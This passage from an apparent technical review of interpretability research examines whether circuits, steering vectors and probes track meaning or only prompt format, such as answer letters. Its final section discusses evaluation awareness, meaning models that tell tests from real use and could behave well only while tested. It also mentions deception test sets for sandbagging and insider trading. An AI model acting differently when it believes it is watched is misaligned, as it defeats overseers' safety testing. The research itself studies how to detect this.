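Even these successes don't necessarily show that the injection transferred a judgment. The latent evaluator includes feed-forward blocks that process the words of the item. Overwriting their activations could make the model process the good sentence instead of the bad one and then form its verdict as usual. One way to test this would be to take the activations from a prompt that contains the good sentence but asks how many words it has. If the verdict still flipped, the injection would be carrying the sentence's content rather than a judgment of it.

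Feldhus and colleagues attribute the failures to the formatters. The inference task has three possible labels, and the late layers of Gemma 3 27B support them fairly evenly, so an injected judgment may not be enough to put one label ahead. On the similarity task, which has yes/no answers, the support is concentrated on one label, and 96.8% of the answers flipped. But the grammar and review tasks also have yes/no answers, and almost none of those flipped in the same model.

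For reviews and response quality, they add that formatters become more selective as models grow. The Qwen results fit this, but the Gemma results give it little support. Gemma's flip rate for reviews rose from 0.0% to 1.1% between the 12- and 27-billion-parameter models, and its fall from 7.7% to 5.3% for response quality is based on very few pairs.

### Whether the shared part depends on the format

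The researchers concede that an injection could also fail because the latent evaluator's activations are themselves specific to the format in some models. They argue against this partly by citing steering experiments, in which a direction taken from one task changed the ratings on another. However, most of those experiments used ratings for both tasks, so they show that the direction works across tasks but don't test whether it works across formats.

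One of the steering experiments did cross formats, and its results favour the alternative. The table shows the average expected rating for sentence similarity before steering, after adding a vector from ratings on a different task, and after adding a vector from yes/no answers about similarity.

| Model | No vector | Different task, same format | Same task, different format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.86 | 4.95 | 2.08 |
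| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.04 | 4.97 | 3.47 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.40 | 4.72 | 2.74 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.94 | 4.98 | 3.01 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.71 | 4.66 | 3.70 |

A vector from ratings of grammar or inference raised the similarity ratings in every model. A vector from verdicts on similarity lowered them in two models, had almost no effect in two others and raised them slightly in Llama 3.1 8B. Feldhus and colleagues take this as support for their split between evaluator and formatters, because the vector can't turn a verdict into a rating. But the vector doesn't need to do that, because the prompt already asks for a rating. The rating formatters should be able to use any judgment that has the same form in both formats. The verdict vector's failure to raise the ratings consistently is easier to explain if the form differs.

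Another possible cause is technical. Before averaging, the method orients each pair by its difference in expected rating, which means little when a prompt asks for "Yes" or "No". If the researchers applied the same rule to the verdict prompts, some of the differences may have cancelled out.

Injecting verdict activations into rating prompts gave similarly weak results. The researchers started with items rated below 4 and injected activations from confidently positive verdicts. In 22 of the 24 combinations, the predicted rating rose to 4 or 5 in fewer than 7% of pairs. The exceptions were response quality in Llama 3.1 8B, at 58.1%, and similarity in Gemma 3 12B, at 37.9%.

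Feldhus and colleagues predicted that the injected judgment would spread across the five competing ratings without concentrating on one. An even spread would give an expected rating of 3, but in Qwen2.5 7B no average exceeded 1.84 after injection, and the grammar average fell from 2.29 to 1.65. Most of the injected judgment apparently had no effect on the ratings, even in the model where injection in the other direction worked best.

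There is stronger evidence that the two formats use the same components than that they share a judgment signal. The same feed-forward blocks and heads contribute in both formats, but in most of these models, what they write into the residual stream seems to depend on the format. Opiełka and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 70B, where three heads mattered for both multiple-choice and open-ended prompts but produced nearly orthogonal outputs.

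### Inferring an answer and putting it into words

The idea that a model performs a common computation and then a format-specific step is older than the work on judges. Tao, Chen and Liu (2024), in *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*, proposed that a model first infers the answer and then verbalizes it in the words the prompt's examples use. They tested this by changing the answer encoding, which maps the meaning of each answer to the words that express it.

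In one run, the examples used the labels "true" and "false", and the model's answer was "true". In another, the examples used "cat" for true and "dog" for false, and the answer to a different question was "dog". Tao and colleagues copied the last token's residual stream from the first run into the second, one layer at a time. There are three main outcomes:

- If the layer is too early, the first run has not yet worked out its answer, and the second run still outputs "dog".
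- If the layer is too late, the first run has already chosen its word, and the output becomes "true".
- If the layer falls between inference and verbalization, the output is "cat", the first run's answer in the second run's words.

"Cat" is the most informative outcome because neither run would have produced it alone. In Gemma 7B, which has 28 layers, this outcome was most frequent around layers 18 to 20 on an inference task. Tao and colleagues regarded a rate of at least 70% as adequate evidence and at least 90% as very strong evidence. They found the same order of stages in models with up to 70 billion parameters, and across inference, sentiment classification and topic classification tasks.

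This experiment gives clearer evidence of a separate last stage than the judge circuits do, but it tests a much smaller change in format. Both runs include worked examples and ask for a one-word label, so only the label words differ. The result is consistent with Wiegreffe and colleagues' finding that Olmo encodes the position of the right option several layers before its letter. It doesn't show that a model infers the answer the same way when the list of options is removed.

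### Clinical triage with and without options

In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) compared multiple-choice with open-ended prompts. They gave three models 60 descriptions of patients' symptoms and asked how urgently each patient needed care. The open-ended prompt contained only the patient's message. The multiple-choice prompt added 50 to 60 tokens at the end, with four lettered options ranging from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department.

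They also trained probes to tell whether a case called for emergency care. The table shows each model's triage accuracy and the area under the ROC curve for the probes (chance is 0.5). In each cell, the first number is for multiple-choice prompts and the second is for open-ended prompts.

| Model | Triage accuracy (%) | Probe on the description | Probe on the last token before the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
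| Gemma 3 4B | 55.0 / 71.7 | 0.954 / 0.962 | 0.871 / 0.879 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 81.7 / 71.7 | 0.993 / 0.994 | 0.836 / 0.796 |
| Qwen3 8B | 75.0 / 68.3 | 0.999 / 1.000 | 0.525 / 0.485 |

The direction of the format effect depended on the model, and the difference for Qwen3 8B was not statistically significant. A related behavioural study, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), found that on the same cases, six models averaged 84.4% when they had to answer with a letter and 78.7% when they answered in free text.

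Fraile Navarro and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that the format affects how the model maps its understanding to an answer more than how it understands the case. The near-identical probe scores on the description can't support this, because the options come after the description and so can't affect the activations there. The researchers acknowledge that this guarantees some of the similarity. A real test would put the options before the description. They moved the instructions to the start in one experiment with Gemma 3 4B, but used it to predict which answers would change rather than to compare how well probes could read urgency.

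The decline in the score by the last token doesn't explain the format effect either, because it is about as large for open-ended prompts. In Gemma 3 12B, the score fell by 0.157 with options and by 0.199 without them. A free-text answer can also run for many words before it gives a recommendation, so the recommendation may not be determined at the first token.

A second analysis split the activations into thousands of features. Features that respond to medical content were active on the description but not at the last token before a multiple-choice answer. At that token in the two Gemma models, features that peaked on the added block accounted for more than 91% of the estimated direct influence on the answer letters. This is unsurprising because the token is at the end of that block, and the researchers don't yet know what those features encode. Changing features linked to the format altered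 at most 2 of 60 answers in Gemma 3 4B, so the analysis doesn't identify a cause.

The behavioural results provide better evidence of a problem with choosing the answer, at least in Gemma 3 4B. In all 14 cases that this model got right only in free text, its multiple-choice answer was B, seeing a doctor within a few weeks, when the right answer was C, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours. Its multiple-choice accuracy rose from 55.0% with the original lettering to an average of 69.8% over the 23 other ways of assigning letters to the options, close to its free-text accuracy. The symptoms and the set of options stayed the same, so most of the loss in multiple-choice accuracy came from how the options were labelled. Changing the letters slightly lowered accuracy in the other two models, and some of their difference between formats remained.

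### Circuits for variants of one task

Smaller prompt changes can also affect circuits. When Feldhus and colleagues reworded the rating instruction, the old and new circuits shared 53% to 75% of the edges that appeared in either, about the same overlap as between circuits from two halves of the same data. When they also renamed labels in the prompt, such as "Sentence" to "Input", the overlap fell to between 42% and 56%. Incidental wording could therefore explain part of a difference between the circuits for two formats.

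Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested how well circuits transfer between variants of a task. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, the complexity or the kind of words, and traced a circuit for each variant in up to three models. They compared 136 pairs of variants by running each circuit on the other variant's prompts. Both circuits transferred in 43 pairs, only one in 86, and neither in 7.

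These totals mostly reflect entity binding, in which the model recalls which object is in which box, because that task accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs. All nine pairs for sequence completion transferred both ways, but only 3 of 21 did for indirect object identification, in which the model works out who received something. Rai and colleagues counted any loss of faithfulness larger than the estimated noise as a failure, so some failures may be small, though others were large. In Qwen2.5 7B, a circuit for recalling the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts but only 0.27 when the model had to recall the eighth.

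One-way transfer has at least two explanations. One variant may need everything the other needs plus something more, or the two may use different mechanisms that share some parts. The first explanation would be plausible for multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same question if the model had to work out the answer in both but also choose a letter in the multiple-choice version. Rai and colleagues didn't compare these formats, since none of their variants adds answer options.

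A circuit traced on a mix of multiple-choice and open-ended prompts could work on both formats and still contain two mechanisms. Rai and colleagues found a similar result with two tasks when they traced one circuit in Llama 3.1 8B on an equal mixture of arithmetic and entity-binding prompts. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on entity binding, while circuits traced on only one of these tasks scored −0.17 and 0.12 on the other. The mixed circuit combined edges from the two single-task circuits, with 15% of its edges found only in the arithmetic circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 28% in both.

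Earlier work on indirect object identification found much more reuse. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) studied a known circuit in GPT-2 small (124 million parameters). In a typical prompt, John and Mary go to a store and John then gives a drink to someone. The circuit arrives at "Mary" by suppressing the name that appears twice. In one variant, the researchers added a sentence about Mary, so that both names appeared twice. In another, they added two sentences, so that Mary appeared three times. The new circuits used all 26 nodes of the original and added 10 and 20 edges, respectively, to its 110, giving edge overlaps of 92% and 85%. The researchers built these circuits by extending the old one, which favours a high overlap, but the same heads also had the largest effects in a fresh search.

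The original circuit performed better on these variants than the full model did. With three mentions of Mary, the circuit's preference for the right name was 2.6 times as strong as the model's. Nainani and colleagues traced this to their test, which disabled every path outside the circuit, including those that would have carried the information that "Mary" was also repeated. The circuit therefore suppressed only "John", which happened to be the right name to suppress. A circuit can thus perform well in a new format only because the rest of the model has been disabled.

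Changing the format can also alter the balance between two mechanisms without replacing either. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) repeats a 2024 experiment in which a prompt states a falsehood and then restarts the same sentence, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small completed such prompts with the true answer 5% of the time and otherwise copied the false one. When the second sentence was a question instead, such as "What company developed iPhone?", the model gave the true answer 49.8% of the time.

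Rewording the prompt as a question had about as large an effect as intervening on the model. Two heads suppress copying when they attend to the false answer, and multiplying that attention by five raised the share of true answers to the original prompt to 46%. With both changes, GPT-2 gave the true answer on about 64% of the prompts. Recalling and copying still competed in a similar way in the question format, but copying received less support. In Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers found fewer specialized heads, and intervening on the strongest ones raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%.

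### How different circuits can implement one mechanism

A circuit-tracing algorithm searches for a small set of edges that is enough to reproduce a behaviour, and a model can contain several such sets. For example, heads A and B might send the same information to a later head that needs it from only one of them. An algorithm might test the edge from A and then the edge from B, discarding each one if its removal changes the output by less than 0.10.

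On one set of prompts, removing A changes the output by 0.09, so the algorithm discards A. B is then the only source of the information, so the algorithm keeps it. On a second set, removing A changes the output by 0.11, so the algorithm keeps A and then discards B. The two circuits therefore keep different edges, although the model does the same thing on both sets of prompts.

Bayat Makou and colleagues traced 75 circuits for a copying task with common and rare words in five Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. The circuits looked specialized for words of a particular frequency, but the edges found for only one frequency usually helped with the others too. The researchers call this mismatch "phantom specialization". In the four larger models, a core of edges common to most frequencies recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

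They also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to copy a word from the prompt after one cue and to recall a memorized word after a different cue. Removing parts of these models showed directly that six of them used different parts for the two rules, and in those six the circuits differed in both structure and function.

The way researchers run a circuit can hide differences between answer formats. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of every part in a circuit, even those the tracing algorithm discarded. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. A transfer test run this way may therefore succeed because of connections that aren't in the circuit.

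Circuit overlap also depends on the tracing method. Feldhus and colleagues found that, on the same inference prompts, circuits from edge attribution shared only 2% to 3% of their edges with circuits from an algorithm that tests edges one at a time. That comparison used only 10 pairs of prompts, but it shows that a low overlap may reveal little about the model. In Rai and colleagues' study, the median overlap was 0.54 for pairs of circuits that transferred both ways and 0.55 for pairs that transferred only one way, so overlap couldn't distinguish these outcomes.

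Conversely, the same parts can carry different information. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite 2026 work by Franco and colleagues, who found that a head can keep its general role in indirect object identification while the signals inside it change with the prompt's template. In the judge circuits, the nine heads found only in the rating circuit may also be able to contribute to verdicts, and the three shared heads may carry different signals in each format. Removing the nine heads and measuring both ratings and verdicts would test whether they are specific to ratings.

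## Steering gains when the answer labels are reassigned

Tao and colleagues changed the words that stand for each answer to find out when a model chooses them. Changing the labels can also reveal what a steering vector does. Suppose a researcher builds a vector from prompts in which C means "expected", and adding it makes the model answer C more often. The vector could be changing the model's judgment or only making the letter C more likely. If C is then given a different meaning, a vector that favours the letter should still increase C answers, while one that changes the judgment should increase whichever label now means "expected".

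### Contrastive activation addition

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* introduced the standard way to build a steering vector from multiple-choice questions. Each question has two options, such as refusing a request and complying with it. The researcher runs each question once with the letter of the option that shows the behaviour at the end and once with the other letter, and stores the residual stream at the final letter each time. The vector is another difference of means, since it averages the difference between the two stored activations over all the questions.

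If refusing is always option A, every activation difference used to build the steering vector contains both "refuse minus comply" and "A minus B", and so does their average. The vector would then raise the score on any test with the same lettering, whether the refusal part or the letter part caused the increase. If refusing is A in half of the questions and B in the other half, the letter parts cancel in the average. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) randomised the letters for this reason in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*.

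The answer letters still affected steering after they were randomised. Across 40 datasets, Tan and colleagues found that a vector often worked better when the desired answer had one letter than when it had the other, and the better letter varied between datasets. For several datasets, steering moved almost half of the individual answers in the wrong direction.

Still, there is evidence that these vectors encode more than the answer letter. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* compared a refusal vector with the model's activations on ordinary text. The similarity was positive on phrases such as "I cannot help" and negative on a phrase about hacking into a friend's Instagram account, a pattern that a preference for A over B would not produce.

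A steering vector can also contain a preference for one answer when the answers have no letter labels. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes vectors made by subtracting a model's failures from its successes on a task with two answers, "entailment" and "contradiction". If most of the failures are on contradictions, the vector points towards answering "entailment", whether or not that is right.

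### Six ways to assign three meanings

*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether steering follows the meaning of an answer or its label. It used NormBank, a dataset in which a model judges whether a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected in a given context. For example, cooking food on a boat is expected of the chef but taboo for the engineer. Each pair of prompts describes the same behaviour in the same setting and differs only in a detail such as the person's role.

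The researchers built vectors for three contrasts (taboo to normal, taboo to expected, and normal to expected) in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Unlike in the original method, the prompts stop at "Answer:", before any letter, and A always means taboo, B normal and C expected. At that point the model is about to answer C for the chef and A for the engineer, so the difference between the two states contains "C minus A" as well as "expected minus taboo". The researchers introduced this format confound on purpose.

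Gao and colleagues then kept each vector fixed and tested it on new items under all six assignments of the three meanings to the three letters. Consider the vector from taboo to expected when A means expected, B means taboo and C means normal. If the vector changes the judgment, A should gain on B. If it favours the old letters, C should gain on A, even though A is now the intended answer. Writing Δ for the change that steering causes, the two effects are

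$$\text{meaning effect} = \Delta\log P(\mathrm{A}) - \Delta\log P(\mathrm{B})$$

$$\text{label effect} = \Delta\log P(\mathrm{C}) - \Delta\log P(\mathrm{A})$$

Across the three contrasts and four models, the average label effect under this assignment was 3.00, which multiplies the odds of the old target letter over the old source letter by about 20. The average meaning effect was −0.33, so steering slightly lowered the odds of the intended answer. These figures, like those in the table, were calculated after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length.

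| A, B and C mean | Label effect | Meaning effect |
|---|---|---|
| taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

Under the original assignment, the two effects are the same quantity, so a gain of 4.63 can't show which explanation is right. After every reassignment, the label effect was the larger of the two.

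The negative numbers do not mean that the vectors push the model away from the intended meaning. In the worked example, a vector that only raised C and lowered A would also lower A relative to B, which counts as a negative meaning effect. Averaging over all six assignments removes this side effect, because each meaning then has each letter equally often. The averages are 3.60 for the label and 1.02 for the meaning. Their sum, about 4.6, is almost exactly the gain under the original assignment, as expected if the two effects add. On this calculation, about 78% of the original gain came from the labels and the rest from the meaning.

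Another result suggests that the vectors carry some meaning. Gao and colleagues asked the models to answer with the words "taboo", "normal" and "expected", and then with invented codewords such as "wug" for expected. In both cases, the vectors moved the answer towards the intended meaning in all 12 combinations of model and contrast. A preference for the letter C can't explain this, but a preference for a position in the list might explain the codeword result, because the prompt defined the codewords in the same order as the original letters.

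### Separating the label from the row

In the six assignments above, A is always on the first row and C on the last, so an apparent preference for C could be a preference for the last option. To distinguish these preferences, Gao and colleagues combined the six assignments with three sets of labels (A/B/C, X/Y/Z and 1/2/3) and six row orders, for 108 conditions. They matched labels by their place in the series, or label index, so Z and 3 correspond to C.

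For example, suppose X means expected, Y means taboo and Z means normal, and the options appear in the order Z, X, Y. For the vector from taboo to expected, a meaning effect raises X relative to Y. A label-index effect raises Z relative to X, because Z is the third label and X is the first. A row effect raises Y relative to Z, because Y is on the third row and Z is on the first. The table shows the average effects, without the adjustment for random vectors.

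| Model | Meaning | Label index | Row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.20 | 1.55 | 1.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.35 | 2.02 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.09 |

The label index had a larger effect than the row in every model, and than the meaning in every model except Qwen. Confusion about the new labels is not a good explanation, because the averages include only conditions in which the model passed a test of what each label meant. The label index also had the largest effect on average for the 309 pairs that the models answered correctly without steering under all six letter assignments.

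The steering vectors mostly favour particular letters, with a much weaker tendency to favour the corresponding label in another series. In Mistral, the effect was 4.68 with A/B/C, 0.97 with X/Y/Z and 0.32 with digits. In Gemma, it was 3.36 with A/B/C, 0.28 with X/Y/Z and 0.42 with digits. The term "label index" therefore makes the effect sound more abstract than it is, and Gao and colleagues caution that their results don't show that the models represent an abstract index. Chinchilla's correct-letter heads were similarly tied to particular labels.

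### Where the preference for letters comes from

All the results so far come from vectors taken about three-quarters of the way through each model. When Gao and colleagues repeated the letter reassignments at other depths with vectors of equal length, they found that depth affected whether meaning or label had the larger effect. Measured as changes in probability, the meaning effect was larger by 0.061 at half depth, but the label effect was larger by 0.098 at 62.5% depth and by 0.236 at 75%.

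This limits how far the main result applies to ordinary steering, which often uses earlier layers. Tan and colleagues, for example, steered Llama 2 7B at layer 13 of 32. The change with depth also fits Wiegreffe and colleagues' finding that Olmo determines an answer's position several layers before its symbol.

Gao and colleagues also took vectors from the end of the scenario, before the question and the options appear. The label effect fell by 98.3%, from 0.218 to 0.004. This shows that the preference for letters depends on the model having read the options. The meaning effect also fell, from 0.017 to 0.007, and the early vectors barely changed the answers, so they were not a cleaner source of meaning. The model may not have computed the judgment by that point, because it had read that it would be classifying a behaviour under a social norm but had not yet read the question or the three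 possible answers.

A third experiment looked for the part of the vector that changes the letters. For each pair of letters a and b, Gao and colleagues calculated the gradient

$$g = \nabla_h\,[z(a) - z(b)]$$

where h is the residual stream at the last token and z is a letter's logit. The gradient is the direction that raises a's logit relative to b's most quickly. Between 4 and 16 directions, depending on the model, captured most of these gradients. The researchers then split the steering vector into the part that lies along these directions and the part at right angles to them:

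$$v = v_{\parallel} + v_{\perp}$$

The first part had 15.4% of the vector's squared length but kept 96.3% of the label effect. The second part had the other 84.6% and kept 1.0%.

The letter-sensitive directions were chosen for their influence on letters, so it is unsurprising that they account for the vector's effect on letters. They may also represent more than letters. If later layers turn a judgment into a letter, the direction for that judgment will also have a gradient. The result for the rest of the vector is more informative, because removing the letter-sensitive directions did not uncover a strong effect on meaning. That effect was 0.018 for the whole vector and 0.006 for the rest. Most of the vector's length therefore had little influence on either the letter or the meaning of the answer.

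### Exceptions in Qwen and Social Chemistry 101

The preference for old labels seen with contrastive activation addition also appeared with Inference-Time Intervention, which adds vectors to the outputs of selected attention heads. In three models tested on NormBank, label effects after reassignment ranged from 6.26 to 7.34 and meaning effects from −3.05 to 1.71. Gao and colleagues left out Llama because the method did not raise its score even under the original assignment.

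Qwen2.5 7B is an exception, but only a partial one on NormBank. Across the 108 conditions, meaning had the largest effect, but the label index and the row also had substantial effects. In the test at different depths, which used only the labels A, B and C, the label effect was largest in Qwen too at three-quarters depth. Qwen's reversal on NormBank therefore depends partly on including other labels, which weaken the preference for letters.

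The exception is clearer on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In Qwen, the meaning effect was larger than the label effect under all five reassignments, by an average of 1.97. In Gemma, Mistral and Llama, the label effect was larger, by 3.09, 2.65 and 1.27. Qwen was often the most accurate model without steering, but low accuracy probably doesn't explain the larger label effects in the other models. Gemma had the largest gap in favor of the old labels, and it got about two-thirds of the questions right, twice the rate from guessing.

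Social Chemistry 101 contains short descriptions of actions, which the models judged as bad, ok or good. On this dataset, the four models on average followed the meaning. The meaning effect was larger under all five reassignments, by 0.087 to 0.126 in probability. Individual models varied, and under one reassignment only two of the four had a positive meaning effect.

Several things besides the subject could explain this result. The pairs contrast unrelated actions instead of one action in two contexts, and the prompts and steering strength also differ. Most importantly, Gao and colleagues took the vectors for Llama, Mistral and Gemma from about halfway through the models, where the NormBank vectors had also favoured the meaning. The exception may therefore be due more to the layer than to the dataset. Repeating the test three-quarters of the way through the models would help settle this.

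### The same vectors with open-ended prompts

A vector that follows the meaning of lettered options may still fail when the prompt lists none. Tan and colleagues described open-ended generation as "the setting of ultimate interest", but they measured steering almost entirely with multiple choice because open-ended answers are hard to score objectively. To justify this, they cited earlier work, including the original paper on contrastive activation addition, which they said found that scores in the two formats generally correlate. But *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes the contrastive activation addition paper as reporting limited transfer to open-ended prompts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers still evaluate steering mostly with multiple choice.

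Gao and colleagues checked the assumption with the published method's vectors for hallucination, refusal and sycophancy in two Llama 2 chat models. For multiple choice, they measured the change in the log-probability gap between the two letters. For open-ended answers, they took the median of three language models' ratings of the behaviour from 0 to 10. These ratings agreed closely with human scores on 180 answers. Asterisks mark statistically significant open-ended changes.

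| Behaviour | Model | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Llama 2 7B | +2.82 | +0.29 |
| Hallucination | Llama 2 13B | +3.81 | +2.72* |
| Refusal | Llama 2 7B | +2.80 | −0.36 |
| Refusal | Llama 2 13B | +3.76 | +0.10 |
| Sycophancy | Llama 2 7B | −0.29 | +1.74* |
| Sycophancy | Llama 2 13B | −0.66 | +0.49 |

Averaged over the two models, the results from the two formats agree for hallucination but differ for refusal and sycophancy. The refusal vectors had a large effect on lettered answers and no clear effect on open-ended ones. The sycophancy vectors did not raise the multiple-choice score but made open-ended answers more sycophantic. However, the agreement on hallucination comes from the larger model, and most of the increase in open-ended sycophancy comes from the smaller one.

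When Gao and colleagues swapped A and B, the refusal and hallucination vectors kept 94% to 110% of their multiple-choice effect. These vectors therefore followed the content of the options, and a preference for letters does not explain the refusal result. Nor does every vector built by contrastive activation addition have the strong preference for letters seen on NormBank, where the lettering never varied during extraction.

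Part of the disagreement may come from how the researchers ran the tests. They used twice the steering strength for open-ended prompts, which could help explain why sycophancy increased only there. The stronger steering can't explain why refusal did not increase, but the models may already have been refusing nearly every request, leaving little room for an increase. One of the three judges recorded an average change of exactly zero with no spread, as expected if the scores were already at the top of the scale.

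### Steering within a capability limit

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, found a similar mismatch in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each behaviour, Raj used multiple-choice questions to choose the steering layer and strength, while limiting the loss of accuracy on three capability tests. Raj scored answers by their meaning, regardless of letter. The chosen settings produced an average gain of 12.4 percentage points on new multiple-choice questions, compared with 12.5 on the questions used for selection.

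Raj then tested settings that allowed a loss of up to 3 points on the capability tests, using 24 open-ended prompts for each of three behaviours. A language model rated the answers from 0 to 4.

| Behaviour | Steered away from it | No steering | Steered towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

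Sycophancy was the only behavior that steering could both increase and reduce. Steering could reduce refusal but not increase it, which fits the results from Gao and colleagues. Hallucination increased slightly whether Raj steered to increase or reduce it. The hallucination vectors worked, however, on new two-option questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, in seven of eight combinations of model and direction, so new subject matter alone probably doesn't explain the failure on open-ended prompts.

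In 12 of 288 sets of answers in the open-ended test, Llama 3.1 8B kept writing until it reached the limit of 4,096 tokens, a problem that a one-letter answer can't show. Raj excluded these sets before scoring, so the table leaves out some of the worst effects of steering. No one checked the judge's ratings against human ones.

Multiple-choice capability tests may also miss damage from steering. The three tests that Raj used to limit the damage all ask the model to choose between given answers. On GSM8K, where the model writes out solutions to arithmetic problems, steering lowered accuracy by an average of 10.2 percentage points. The format may not be responsible, since GSM8K also tests a different skill. Only 14 of the 56 individual settings showed a clear decline.

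### What agreement between formats means

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, concluded that findings from multiple choice generalise to open-ended answers. They compared four ways of building steering vectors for seven behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. The mean difference performed best for all seven behaviours in multiple choice and for four with open-ended prompts. For the other three, a classifier-based method performed best and the mean difference came second.

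This agreement is only moderate, and it concerns which method works best. Im and Li also built new vectors from open-ended answers for the open-ended test, so they did not test whether a vector built from lettered answers works without options. Their refusal results again differed in size between the formats. In multiple choice, the average probability of the refusing answer was 88% with positive steering and 23% with negative steering. With open-ended prompts, the two directions differed by only 0.4 points on a scale from 1 to 10. However, the comparison favours multiple choice, because they chose the best steering strength for it but used a fixed strength for open-ended prompts.

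*Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) reports closer agreement between the two formats on the narrower question of whether a constraint designed to make steering safer preserves steering's intended effects. Both formats indicated that it largely does. The paper treats its multiple-choice results as a sanity check and relies mainly on open-ended answers.

Hundia and colleagues also built separate vectors for each format, covering five behaviours in three models. They measured how well the training examples separate along a vector, using the discriminability index

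$$d' = \frac{|\bar p^{+} - \bar p^{-}|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(s_+^2 + s_-^2)}}$$

where the numerator is the distance between the average positions of the positive and negative examples along the vector, and $s_+^2$ and $s_-^2$ are their variances. Trying only the three layers with the highest index recovered a median of 97% of the best possible improvement in multiple choice. With open-ended prompts it recovered 90% to 100%, depending on which tokens supplied the vector.

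The same measurements were also used to tell whether steering had worked on individual questions. In multiple choice, an answer's position along the vector indicated this almost perfectly for three of the five behaviours, but with open-ended prompts the relationship was inconsistent across behaviours and models. A finding about which layer to steer can therefore generalise to open-ended prompts even when a finding about individual answers does not.

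The open-ended vectors also suggest that hallucination is not inherently hard to steer. In Llama 3.1 8B, Hundia and colleagues raised the hallucination score from 0.26 to 0.98, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a vector averaged over the tokens of open-ended answers. Raj's vectors, built from lettered answers, had no consistent effect across four models, including Llama 3.1 8B. But Hundia and colleagues also allowed stronger steering and set no limit on how much capability the model could lose. Building one vector from each format, then testing both vectors in both formats at the same strength, would show how much of the difference comes from the prompts used to build the vector.

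## Probes that detect the format instead of the concept

Researchers can change what the answer letters stand for to test whether a steering vector follows the meaning or the letter. A linear probe doesn't change the model's output, so they can judge it only by its score. If the prompt format is confounded with the concept, a probe that detects only the format can score perfectly.

### Reading evaluation awareness from activations

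Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. A model with this ability could behave well during safety tests and differently afterwards. Asking a model whether it is being tested is a poor way to measure this ability, because the question suggests a test. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) therefore looks for it in the activations of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct.

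Most of their results come from one probe, which they built from 203 questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?" Each question had the options Yes and No, and they subtracted the activations for "No" from those for "Yes", as in contrastive activation addition. They balanced the answer letters A and B, but the probe's direction could still encode a general difference between "yes" and "no", because answering "yes" to these questions means saying that it is a test.

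Nguyen and colleagues scored each new prompt by averaging its dot product with this direction over all its tokens. On a set of prompts from tests and from ordinary use, the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) was 0.816, meaning that a randomly chosen test prompt scored as more test-like than a randomly chosen ordinary one 81.6% of the time. Prompt length alone gave 0.584 and the number of special characters 0.598, so they conclude that the probe had learned more than surface cues. They also used these prompts to choose the best of 80 layers, so the AUROC of 0.816 is slightly inflated.

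Length and special characters are weak substitutes for format because neither measures whether a prompt lists options or poses a word problem. The probe classified some user requests as tests when they resembled benchmark problems, such as a request to find the three least common values in a list.

Nguyen and colleagues also applied the probe to four sets of prompts that researchers use to test for deception. It classified between 37% and 100% of each set as test-like, which they interpret as a sign that models may recognise these tests as artificial. One set asks the model to underperform on multiple-choice questions, so format might explain why the probe classified 94% of it as test-like. But a list of options can't explain why it classified 100% of the insider trading set that way, because that set consists of long transcripts from a simulated stock trader.

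Even if the training prompts share a format, a probe can score well by detecting format when the test prompts differ in it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built a direction from 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt introduces a real user and the other an AI evaluator. In six models of up to 49 billion parameters, the direction separated users' chats from questions in an honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. But a direction that partly encoded a formal or structured style could also have separated them. Random directions did worse, but that doesn't rule out an effect of style, because a random direction is unlikely to encode style either.

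### Crossing context with format

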